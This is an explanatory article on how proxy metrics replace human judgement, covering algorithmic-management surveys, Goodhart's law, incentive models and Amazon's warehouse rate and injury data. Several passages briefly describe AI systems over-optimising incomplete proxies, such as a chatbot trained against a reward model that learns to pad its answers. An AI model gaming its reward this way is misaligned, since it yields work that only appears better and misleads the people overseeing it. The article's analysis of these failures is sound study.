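# Proxy metrics in place of human judgement: algorithmic management and recommender systems

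## What it means to manage by proxy

Organisations often have to act on qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as whether an employee works well or whether an article deserves a reader's time. They commonly act instead on a number that usually correlates with the quality. A supervisor who wants to know whether a warehouse packer works well can watch for an hour. The supervisor will notice the packer's speed, but also whether the glassware has enough padding, whether the packer helped a new colleague, and whether a slow half-hour followed a conveyor breakdown. Software that counts packages per hour captures only the speed, but it does so for every packer on every shift, at almost no cost.

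Packages per hour is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something hard to measure. A proxy can sit in a monthly report that nobody acts on. It becomes a *target* when rewards, penalties or automatic decisions depend on it, for example when the slowest packers each week get a warning. The supervisor has *discretion*, the authority to decide a case on its circumstances, even against the score. A supervisor who sees a low count can remember that the conveyor broke down and decide not to give a warning. If software issues the warnings automatically, the breakdown makes no difference unless someone recorded it and someone else wrote a rule for it.

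Algorithmic management and recommender systems both now rely on proxies at a very large scale. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software in place of human managers to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. A *recommender system* is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products that a user sees. It relies on recorded clicks, comments and viewing time, together called *engagement*, instead of a newspaper editor's judgement about what is worth reading.

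A shift-scheduling program and a video feed both deal with far more cases than any staff could judge one at a time, so they act automatically, and they can act only on what somebody has recorded. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, point out that a system can track only activity that fits into code, so work that leaves no data may be overlooked. A delivery driver's location leaves data, but the driver's patience with a confused customer usually doesn't, and neither does a viewer's regret at having stayed up until two in the morning. People still fill some of these gaps in ordinary workplaces, where full automation of management is impossible, according to a European Commission framework paper, *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*.

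There are still good reasons to use measures. A count is inexpensive to collect and applies the same rule to everyone, and a worker or an auditor can check it more easily than a supervisor's impression. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) lists efficiency, consistency and objectivity among the potential gains. In some settings, including hiring, scores have done better than managers' judgement.

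### How common algorithmic management is

The highest figures come from a survey published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the survey, which covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Researchers gave the managers a list of 15 uses of software, of which four instruct workers (such as by allocating schedules), seven monitor them (such as by tracking work speed, location or the tone of calls) and four evaluate them (setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard). They counted a firm as an adopter of algorithmic management if it used at least one of the 15. By that standard, 90% of American firms were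 adopters, against an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

The OECD's definition covers the collection of worker data even where no software processes it, so a firm that logs its employees' hours electronically can qualify. The OECD attributes the high adoption rates to this broad definition. The figures for evaluation tools are more informative, because those tools turn a proxy into a target. Their adoption averaged 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan. In the United States, about 90% of firms used them, and more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. Across all six countries, tools that reward good performance (23%) were more common than tools that sanction poor performance (14%).

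Of the managers surveyed, 60% thought the software improved their own decisions, though the OECD did not test this against outcomes. Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used such tools reported at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision turned out wrong. Almost as many (27%) could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

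The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, asked workers instead of managers. Its interviewers telephoned randomly chosen mobile numbers in all 27 EU member states between October 2024 and January 2025 and spoke to 70,316 people of working age. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues report the answers to eight questions about automated management:

| What workers reported | Share of EU workers |
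| --- | --- |
| A device automatically allocates their rosters or shift hours | 24% |
| A device automatically allocates their tasks | 21% |
| They automatically receive points, prizes or stars for performance | 13% |
| A leaderboard or dashboard automatically ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| They have to follow automated instructions from a device | 10% |
| Their shifts could automatically disappear if their rating falls below a minimum | 7% |
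| A device automatically sets the speed of their work | 5% |
| Online customer ratings automatically determine their tasks or shifts | 4% |

These figures depend on how the questions were worded. The interviewers asked whether workers had their rosters or shift hours "automatically allocated" to them through a device, and gave computers, phones and apps as examples. A worker whose human manager draws up the rota and sends it out through an app might reasonably answer yes, so the 24% could be too high. The question about ratings was whether shifts *could* be "automatically cancelled or suspended", so workers who answered yes had not necessarily lost one. The survey may also undercount automated management, because some workers will not know that software, and not a manager, gave them a task. The figures also vary widely by country. In Spain, 16% of workers said that a low rating could cost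 them shifts, compared with 1% in Finland.

The two surveys give very different figures, mostly because they counted different things. The Joint Research Centre's 2022 pilot found that about one in five German workers and one in three Spanish workers were subject to at least one automated form of management, while the OECD's adoption rate is 78% in both countries. The OECD counts a firm as an adopter if it uses even one tool, including when the tool doesn't affect all its employees. The Joint Research Centre also treats monitoring as a separate subject, and monitoring is more widespread. Employers digitally track the working hours of 37% of EU workers. The Joint Research Centre's survey of workers is the better guide to how many people have software directing or scoring their work. In the EU they are a substantial minority, and the practices with the most direct consequences, such as cancelling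 shifts over a rating, affect fewer than one worker in ten.

The effects of such software on jobs are harder to determine from a survey. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that workers under more algorithmic management had slightly less autonomy and more night work, but the correlations are tiny (none of those they report exceeds 0.07 in either direction) and do not establish a cause. *Algorithmic management and working conditions in Europe* (Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani, 2026), a later analysis of the same survey, associates algorithmic management with more intense work, and with worse outcomes when several practices apply to the same worker.

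### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The best-known statement of what can go wrong with a target comes from monetary policy. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart discussed the new doctrine that central banks should steer the economy by setting targets for money supply growth. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he considered this a throwaway remark.

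The original claim of Goodhart's law is narrower than the popular version. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that it concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, not spurious correlations. Suppose bank deposits and total spending have risen and fallen together for twenty years, so a central bank caps deposit growth to restrain spending. To keep the business, banks move customers into accounts that fall outside the official definition of a deposit. Deposit growth slows as planned, but spending carries on as before, and the two no longer move together.

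The same reasoning applies to the packer. When nobody's pay depends on the packing count, the fastest packers may well be the most experienced and careful, and an analyst would then find a real correlation between speed and good work. That correlation may not hold once the count decides who keeps a job, because packers then have a reason to skip the padding to raise their count.

In the 1970s Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated a related idea now called Campbell's law. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will tend to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Versions of the idea date from 1969, so it probably came before Goodhart's.

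One of Campbell's examples compares vote counts with census figures in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions against fraud in the vote counts but few in the census, which would have been easy to falsify. Yet people there widely trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until shortly before Campbell wrote. On this account, the trouble starts when people use a number to make decisions, however carefully it was designed, which is why the difference between a proxy and a target matters so much.

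The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people quote today: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the spread of audits in British universities, and restates a line by Keith Hoskin, who had written about the history of accountability the year before. Goodhart's original remark came from central banking and was about the relationship between two quantities in an economy, whereas Strathern's sentence covers any measure. Her sentence is also more absolute, since Goodhart said only that regularities *tend* to collapse. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) also note that later writers have interpreted the law more widely than its original wording, and they use the name for several distinct failures, which they model formally. Goodhart's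 law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

### Lost information, gaming and damage

People who cite Goodhart's law often treat three claims as one: that the measure loses information, that people game it, and that the thing it stands for gets worse. Any of these can be true while another is false.

Strathern's own example is the 2.1, the second-highest class of degree at British universities. Strathern argued that the more students come to expect a 2.1, the less well examination results distinguish one student from another. An employer then learns less from the grade on a CV. This can happen without any cheating, and even if students have learned more than earlier students did.

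*Gaming* means raising the measured number in a way that doesn't improve, or that harms, what the number stands for. Campbell, drawing on work by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, described police departments whose superiors judged them by the clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate without solving more crimes by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. In Texarkana, an experimental programme paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. The agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and the contractors cited this in their defence.

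A target can also damage what the metric is supposed to measure. Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, because each confession improved the police clearance rate. He believed that some of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. The target had changed how the courts treated people, as well as distorting the statistic.

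Damage doesn't require dishonesty either. Campbell also described an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. When the office instead rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the placements were real, but staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

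Campbell took these cases seriously but called the evidence mostly anecdotal. Each of the three claims needs a different kind of evidence. To show that a measure has lost information, a researcher has to compare it with some other indicator of the same quality, before and after it became a target. Showing gaming requires evidence of what people did, from records, interviews or an outside inspection like the one that exposed the Texarkana contractors. Showing damage requires a separate measure of the quality itself, and organisations often adopt a proxy because they have no such measure.

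## Why pursuing a proxy can damage what it leaves out

The staff at Campbell's employment office had limited hours, and their superiors rewarded only one use of them, so the staff neglected the applicants who were hardest to place. Economists have a standard model of this situation, which shows when rewarding counted work does more harm than offering no reward.

### Counted and uncounted work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The efforts t = (t₁, t₂, …), one for each task, bring the employer a benefit B(t) and impose a burden C(t) on the worker in fatigue and time. The employer cannot see the efforts, only a measurement x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the average result of those efforts and ε is random error. The wage is αx + β, a fixed sum β plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance.

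The worker chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus the cost of effort and an allowance for risk, since luck can move the bonus. An efficient contract sets α to maximise the total gain to both sides, B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ², given how the worker will respond. Here r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. In a job with one task, the bonus has to balance effort against risk, but when there are two tasks it also affects how the worker divides attention between them.

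Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills (t₁) but not curiosity or creative thinking (t₂). The best bonus rate is then:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more of each kind of teaching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each kind becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which more of one makes the other more tiring. If the two compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive. The numerator is then the benefit of extra work on basic skills minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. The measurement error σ² appears only in the denominator, so this subtraction would remain even if the test measured basic skills perfectly. If the displaced teaching is worth more than the gain, the formula gives a negative bonus.

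A fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a building contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and careful workmanship, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, however small, each hour of careful work costs the contractor money, and the contractor puts all the effort into speed. If a job done without care is worthless, the bonus destroys all the value of the work.

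Suppose a worker divides 10 hours between x hours of counted work and y hours of uncounted care, and the true value of the result is √x + √y, so the first hour of either activity adds more than the tenth. An even split gives the highest possible total, 4.47. The employer then starts to reward only √x.

| Hours of counted work and care | Measure (√x) | Change in measure | True value (√x + √y) | Change in true value |
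| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | – | 4.47 | – |
| 6 and 4 | 2.45 | +10% | 4.45 | −0.5% |
| 8 and 2 | 2.83 | +26% | 4.24 | −5% |
| 9 and 1 | 3.00 | +34% | 4.00 | −11% |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | +41% | 3.16 | −29% |

The last row shows a worker who responds only to the reward. An employer who sees only the measure would record a 41% improvement while the true value fell by 29%. Most of the loss comes from giving up the last hour of care, while giving up the first hour reduces the true value very little. The result also depends on the starting point. A worker who had been spending two hours on counted work and eight on care would have produced 4.24, so a reward that moved three hours from care to counted work would have raised both the measure and the true value.

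Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence for the model is indirect. They cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent representatives when individual performance was hard to measure, and they note that factories paying by the piece often monitor quality closely. Both patterns fit the model, but neither shows how much quality a badly designed bonus destroys.

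### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

In the multitask model, a worker causes the damage by moving effort from one task to another. A proxy can also mislead when nobody changes their behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary error in the measure. Suppose a call centre gives each employee a score equal to true skill plus luck, such as an easy run of callers. Skill and luck are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and luck averages zero. If the average score is 100 and one employee scores 120, skill and luck each account for 10 of the extra 20 points on average. The employee's expected skill is therefore 110, only half as far above average as the score. More generally, the expected share of the extra points due to skill is the variance of skill divided by the sum of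 the variances of skill and luck.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this, but the top scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, treats the regressional case as the easiest to correct. An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to correct for it, which in the call centre means moving each score halfway back to the average. If managers instead take the scores at face value and dismiss everyone who scores below 80, they dismiss people whose expected shortfall in skill is half as large as it looks.

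The option that scores highest on a proxy is likely to be a good choice only if very large errors are rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pursuing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extreme. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. The law is more likely to hold when the gap is long-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. On a video site, for example, a few misleading headlines might attract enormous numbers of clicks, and a system that promotes the most-clicked videos would then promote those.

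*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Among people who watch twenty to sixty minutes of video an evening, longer viewing may well mean greater enjoyment. A feed that learns this pattern and pushes viewing towards five hours will reach people who can't sleep or can't stop, and for them longer viewing may mean less enjoyment. The designers may be unable to foresee this even from accurate data, because few people watched for five hours when the data was collected.

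*Causal* failure happens when an organisation raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts awarding marks for questions. Pupils then ask more questions, including ones that interrupt the lesson. The same can happen with chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model (a program that scores a chatbot's answers) that learns that longer answers tend to be better, which is because they contain more information. Training the chatbot to write more therefore produces longer answers of the same quality.

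*Adversarial* failure requires someone whose aims differ from the organisation's. The usual example, which may not have happened, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Gaming a measure at work or on social media is also adversarial failure. A courier might mark a parcel as delivered before reaching the door, or someone might ask followers to comment with a single word because the feed promotes posts with many comments. Unlike ordinary error, gaming tends to grow as people learn how the measure works, so a test before launch will underestimate the gaming.

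### When the loss has no limit

In the ten-hour example the damage has a limit, because the worker cannot spend less than zero hours on care. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when a machine that pursues an incomplete proxy can make things worse without limit. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the machine's objective mentions only some of them. They assume that:

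- the person always prefers more of each attribute;
- resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so that beyond a certain point more of one means less of another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, and does nothing to protect the attributes that the proxy omits.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the machine could reduce it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. On a feed optimized only for clicks, the variety of content would keep falling for as long as reducing it brought in more clicks.

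The second theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded.) Then, for any level of utility, however terrible, pursuing the proxy will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true of every proxy that leaves something out, however the machine searches.

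A small change to the ten-hour example shows this. Let the true value be ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, and let the employer reward ln x. An even split now gives a value of 3.22. With one minute of care left, the value is −1.79, and with one second it is −5.89. The value keeps falling as care approaches zero, while the measure never rises above about 2.30. The logarithm suits work such as checking a lorry's brakes, where doing none is ruinous, while the square root suits work that can be left undone without serious harm.

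Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a content feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because user attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are difficult, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. From a chronological or random ranking, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. The numbers are invented, so the example cannot be used to estimate how quickly a real platform would reach the turning point. The loss is limited if no attribute can fall below zero. In that case,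 the machine finishes with 7.07 on each of its two targets and zero on the others, a total of 14.1, compared with 20 for an even division.

The theorem does not apply in several ordinary situations. A law or a physical limit may keep an omitted attribute from falling far, or the attributes may be fully interchangeable. If the value of the ten hours were simply x + y, moving all the time to counted work would not reduce it. The theorem also describes what happens eventually, so an organisation that stops early may keep the initial gain. A machine that holds every omitted attribute constant can raise the proxy only in ways that also raise true value, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that holding them all constant is hard without a full list of what to protect.

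Nobody is likely to have a complete objective to give an AI system. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the objectives that designers give these systems with commercial contracts. Such contracts are routinely incomplete because a complete one would cost too much to write and enforce, and because some of the relevant information arrives only later.

### Mistaking the measure for the goal

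A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as though it were the goal. A salesperson might earn a little for every meeting with an interested client and a lot for a sale, but need months after each sale to find another client. If the search takes long enough, the salesperson earns most by continuing to hold meetings and never closing the sale. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, similarly, even a slight reward for an intermediate step can keep an automated system at that step permanently.

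*Surrogation* is losing sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. For example, a manager who adopts a survey score to track customer satisfaction may begin to treat the score as satisfaction itself. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments to test whether pay encourages this. Surrogation was more common among people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than among those whose pay depended on several measures of the same strategy. The researchers' explanation is that people replace the hard question of what is good for the strategy with the easier question of what is good for the number, and that having several imperfect numbers makes this harder to do.

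Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, ran a related experiment with 80 people recruited online. Each played the manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose one of nine ways to cut costs. All nine met the city's numerical standard for water quality, but participants read that lower quality could seriously affect the very old, the very young and the ill. Half the participants received a fixed sum and half received 20% of the savings. Akinyele numbered the options from one to nine and counted higher choices as more surrogation. The fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the bonus group 6.98, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Choices did not differ significantly between participants who read that the city council was rigid about savings and those who read that it was flexible.

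That gap is weak evidence of surrogation, though, because the bonus paid people more for choosing bigger savings. A participant who understood the health risk but wanted the money would have made the same choice as one who had forgotten the risk. A better test would remove the bonus. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper on the roles of measurement and mental effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to produce the effect, even with no pay attached. If that holds outside the laboratory, a dashboard that nobody uses for pay or discipline could still change how managers think. Taking part in choosing the strategy appears to reduce surrogation. Akinyele describes a later experiment by Choi and colleagues in which managers who chose the strategy surrogated less, while those who only discussed it did not clearly benefit.

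The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Value Capture* (2024), describes how a person's own values can change. Someone with rich values that are hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to reason from that version instead. A person who takes up walking for health and pleasure may end up pacing the kitchen at midnight to reach a step count. Surrogation can be a passing error about an employer's strategy, whereas value capture changes what the person wants. Nguyen's account is a philosophical argument and does not estimate how often this happens. Someone chasing a number may want only the reward attached to it, so the chasing alone does not show value capture. It would be stronger evidence if the person kept chasing the number after the reward was removed.

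Algorithmic management may also make colleagues less willing to help one another. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2024) found that people were less motivated to help others when algorithms, rather than humans, carried out management tasks. In the multitask model, helping declines because it takes time away from counted work. The study compared algorithmic with human management, so it suggests that helping could decline even where no target competes with it.

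### When a proxy stays useful

A proxy does least harm when the pressure to improve it is weak compared with people's other reasons for doing the uncounted work. The building contractor had no such reasons, so even the smallest bonus ended all careful work. Suppose instead that the worker with 10 hours takes pride in the full value √x + √y, and the employer adds a bonus worth a fifth of √x. The worker then moves 0.9 hours to counted work, and the true value falls by only 0.4%. A ranking algorithm has no restraint like pride unless its designers build one in, so keeping the pressure moderate is a less reliable safeguard there.

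Using several measures makes surrogation less likely, as Choi and colleagues found, and leaves less of the work uncounted. A *guardrail metric* is a second measure that an organisation adds to detect or limit the damage from pursuing the first. If the employer in the ten-hour example could verify that the worker spent at least three hours on care, true value would fall by at most 2% instead of 29%. This works only if the employer can measure care at least roughly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies to any list of measures that leaves something out, so adding a fourth or fifth measure does not guarantee safety under strong pressure.

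Several measures can also miss the same thing. Patients can judge a doctor's manner at once but often can't judge the treatment, so several satisfaction questions may all reward manner. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) warns that doctors rated by patients may spend less time on difficult clinical decisions, and recommends adding longer-term results such as recovery rates. Manheim suggests making measures harder to game by keeping them secret, selecting them at random or choosing them afterwards, but workers have good reason to object to being judged by rules they cannot see. An earlier version of the paper, Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), suggests an easier precaution, which is to imagine how people could game a measure before introducing it.

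Periodic checks against the goal matter most when the system changes quickly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can get steady improvement from an incomplete proxy by reviewing it at regular intervals and each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. This improvement is guaranteed only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. If the machine may waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

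## Amazon warehouses: items per hour and time off task

Amazon records almost every movement of an item in its fulfilment centres, the warehouses where it stores goods and prepares orders. Stowers put incoming goods on shelves, pickers take out what customers have ordered, and packers box it. In warehouses with robots, the robots bring the shelves to the workers. Amazon needs a barcode scan at each step to know where its stock is, and the same scans show how fast each person works.

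Much of the public evidence on how Amazon uses those scans comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report from the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The committee's majority staff wrote it for their chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, so it is one party's report. It rests mainly on testimony. Nearly 500 workers described their experiences, and the staff carried out 135 interviews. Amazon produced only 285 documents, almost half of them training materials for first-aid staff.

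Amazon objected publicly that 135 people are a tiny fraction of its workforce of more than 800,000. Selection bias is a bigger problem, because workers with an injury or a grievance were probably more likely to come forward. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how the system operates, but not of how many people it harms. The few internal studies that the staff obtained are stronger evidence, because Amazon's own analysts wrote them for its managers.

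### How scans become warnings

A shift begins when the worker scans a badge at a workstation, which links that person to every scan that follows. Items, shelves and containers all have barcodes too, so each scan adds a time, a place and a name to the record. Amazon's software calculates three measures from it:

- the *rate*, the number of units a worker handles per hour;
- *takt time*, the number of seconds between one scan and the next (manufacturers use the term for the pace needed to meet demand);
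- *time off task*, time without scans for which the record contains no accepted reason.

Amazon told the committee that it first counts "unknown idle time", which builds up when a worker is logged in but inactive, or has been logged out for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. Once this passes an hour in a shift, Amazon logs time off task. Under a stricter definition from 2020, time off task began after five unplanned minutes between scans.

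Suppose a stower scans an item every 12 seconds for 50 minutes, and then a conveyor breaks down for ten minutes. The stower's rate for the hour is 250 items instead of 300, the average gap between scans rises from 12 seconds to 14.4, and the system records ten minutes of inactivity. Unless somebody enters a reason, the record looks the same as if the stower had spent those ten minutes chatting. One worker told the committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less between scans over a whole shift, including any time he spent stretching, in the toilet or dealing with a faulty machine.

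Workers in robotic warehouses reported these expected rates:

| Task | Expected units per hour | Seconds per unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packing several items into one package | 200 | 18 |
| Stowing | up to 350 | 10 |
| Picking | up to 450 | 8 |
| Packing small items with a heat-sealing machine | up to 600 | 6 |

The picking figure of 450 came from one worker, and three others gave 350. The heat-sealing figure has better support, since three workers reported it and one photographed a whiteboard showing it. At 600 an hour, a packer repeats the same movements 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks.

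Amazon has said repeatedly that it has no quotas, or no "fixed quotas", a claim the Senate HELP Committee's staff call a word game. Expectations vary with the building, the task and the season. Amazon says that it bases them on what the team at a site is achieving in a given week, and that most people can therefore meet them. Such a standard also rises when the team speeds up. Whether it counts as a quota matters under state laws on warehouse quotas.

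The system for disciplining slow workers compares each person's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building. It applies to entry-level staff who have worked at least 160 hours for the company and at least five hours on the task that week. The slowest 5% may get a write-up, and repeated write-ups end in dismissal, although Amazon says it dismisses very few people this way. In 2020, the system sent automatic write-ups only to people in the slowest 5% who also worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. Without it, the rule would flag somebody every week, since every group has a slowest 5%.

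Workers can also get write-ups for mistakes such as scanning the wrong item. The error count is a guardrail metric that discourages careless speed. It protects the accuracy of orders, but it doesn't protect workers from back injuries.

In at least several warehouses, a program called Apollo also gives junior managers a daily list of audits. The managers have to find the slowest workers, ask them to state their target rate and takt time, and coach them to go faster. In one audit, the manager checks whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen.

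Many workstations also have games in which players advance by working faster. According to the auditing software managers use, players' productivity rises by 20% over time. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not intended to make people work faster.

### Project Soteria

In the first months of the pandemic in 2020, the total injury rate in Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below its 2019 level. In eight of forty weeks it was lower than the latest available industry average, which had never happened before. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why the rate had fallen and to keep it low.

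According to the documents the Senate HELP Committee obtained, the Soteria team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including staffing, the weight workers lifted, the number of items they handled, disciplinary write-ups and earlier injuries. The variables most strongly correlated with injury were the number of orders at a site, the number of products each employee processed per hour and the total weight lifted.

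In early March 2020, Amazon also stopped monitoring rates and allowed unlimited unpaid time off, which lasted until May. About two weeks after it stopped monitoring rates, it paused automatic write-ups for slow work. The Soteria team concluded that this pause had contributed to the fall in injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The team hypothesized that stress and fear of dismissal caused the increase. It also estimated that every 15 additional hours of flexible time off made an average full-time worker 15% less likely to report an injury.

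Neither correlation is enough to show a cause. A worker whose shoulder has begun to hurt may slow down, get a write-up for being slow and report the injury a week later, even though the injury came before the write-up. Time off may also reduce reports more than it reduces injuries, because a sore worker who can stay home for two days may never go to the first-aid station.

While write-ups for speed were on hold, managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety, so workers still faced some disciplinary pressure.

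The team recommended keeping the pause while it continued its research, and giving workers more time off. Amazon's leaders rejected both ideas and, according to the team's August 2020 report, wanted "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries. The team then proposed writing up the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon used 3% when it brought the write-ups back in October 2020, but later returned to 5%. The committee's staff report this temporary change, but also write in places that they saw no evidence of Amazon adopting any of the recommendations.

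The purpose of the analysis changed as well. The team had begun by looking for policies *p* that would make injuries, I(p), as low as possible. By August 2020 it was also looking for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. In symbols, the new problem was:

maximise R(p), subject to I(p) ≤ I₀

Here R(p) is the rate and I₀ is the highest level of injury that the company will accept. The injury rate has become a constraint. If I₀ is the present injury rate, the constraint prevents an increase, but whenever the work becomes safer, the company can speed it up until injuries return to I₀.

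The team calculated that Amazon could raise the rate for pickers from 282 units an hour to 341, or 21%, with no change in injuries. That would have required over 600% more unpaid time off and 26% more staff, bringing staffing to full headcount. The plan also involved many more write-ups, which the same report linked to injuries, but the extra rest and staff would presumably have offset the added risk. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon carried out the plan.

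A trial of job rotation had more encouraging results. Between April and June 2021, pickers at a warehouse in Washington state spent at least a quarter of each shift on another task. Musculoskeletal disorders, such as muscle, tendon and joint injuries, fell by 50%. The average picking rate initially dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end it was higher than before the trial. The trial was small, covering only one warehouse for three months, and the committee does not know whether Amazon made the scheme permanent. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

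### Whether speed caused the injuries

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed slowing the robots to give workers a 10- to 15-second break before each new set of shelves arrived. Amazon's head of workplace safety asked another internal group, Core AI, to check Soteria's analysis. Core AI's economists, engineers and scientists examined data from May 2020 to March 2022 and found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries.

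The group found that faster workers were hurt less often. Those who averaged 250 units an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some people are both less skilled and more prone to injury, a quality it called "frailty". Amazon did not adopt the slower robots.

Core AI's analysts cautioned in their report that they could not follow individuals over time, so someone who had slowed down because of an injury would look like a slow worker who then got hurt. They also cautioned that they knew how fast people worked but not how fast Amazon expected them to work. A packer who comfortably handles 250 units an hour may be at little risk, while one who can manage 200 and needs 250 to avoid a write-up may rush and twist. Both results could be correct, because Core AI compared workers' actual speeds, while Soteria's finding on write-ups concerned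 the pressure to meet a target.

The Senate HELP Committee's staff point out that Core AI evaluated only the proposal to slow the robots. Core AI's review also came two years after Amazon's leaders had rejected the longer pause and the extra time off, so it cannot have been their reason for rejecting them. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, did later criticise the 2020 work in testimony. Nichols was concerned that Soteria had not controlled for confounding factors, and disputed that the pause had caused the fall in injuries.

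A third internal study, from 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses but a weak one or none in several other kinds of building. An Amazon witness called the study unreliable because it did not account for variables such as how long workers had been in their jobs.

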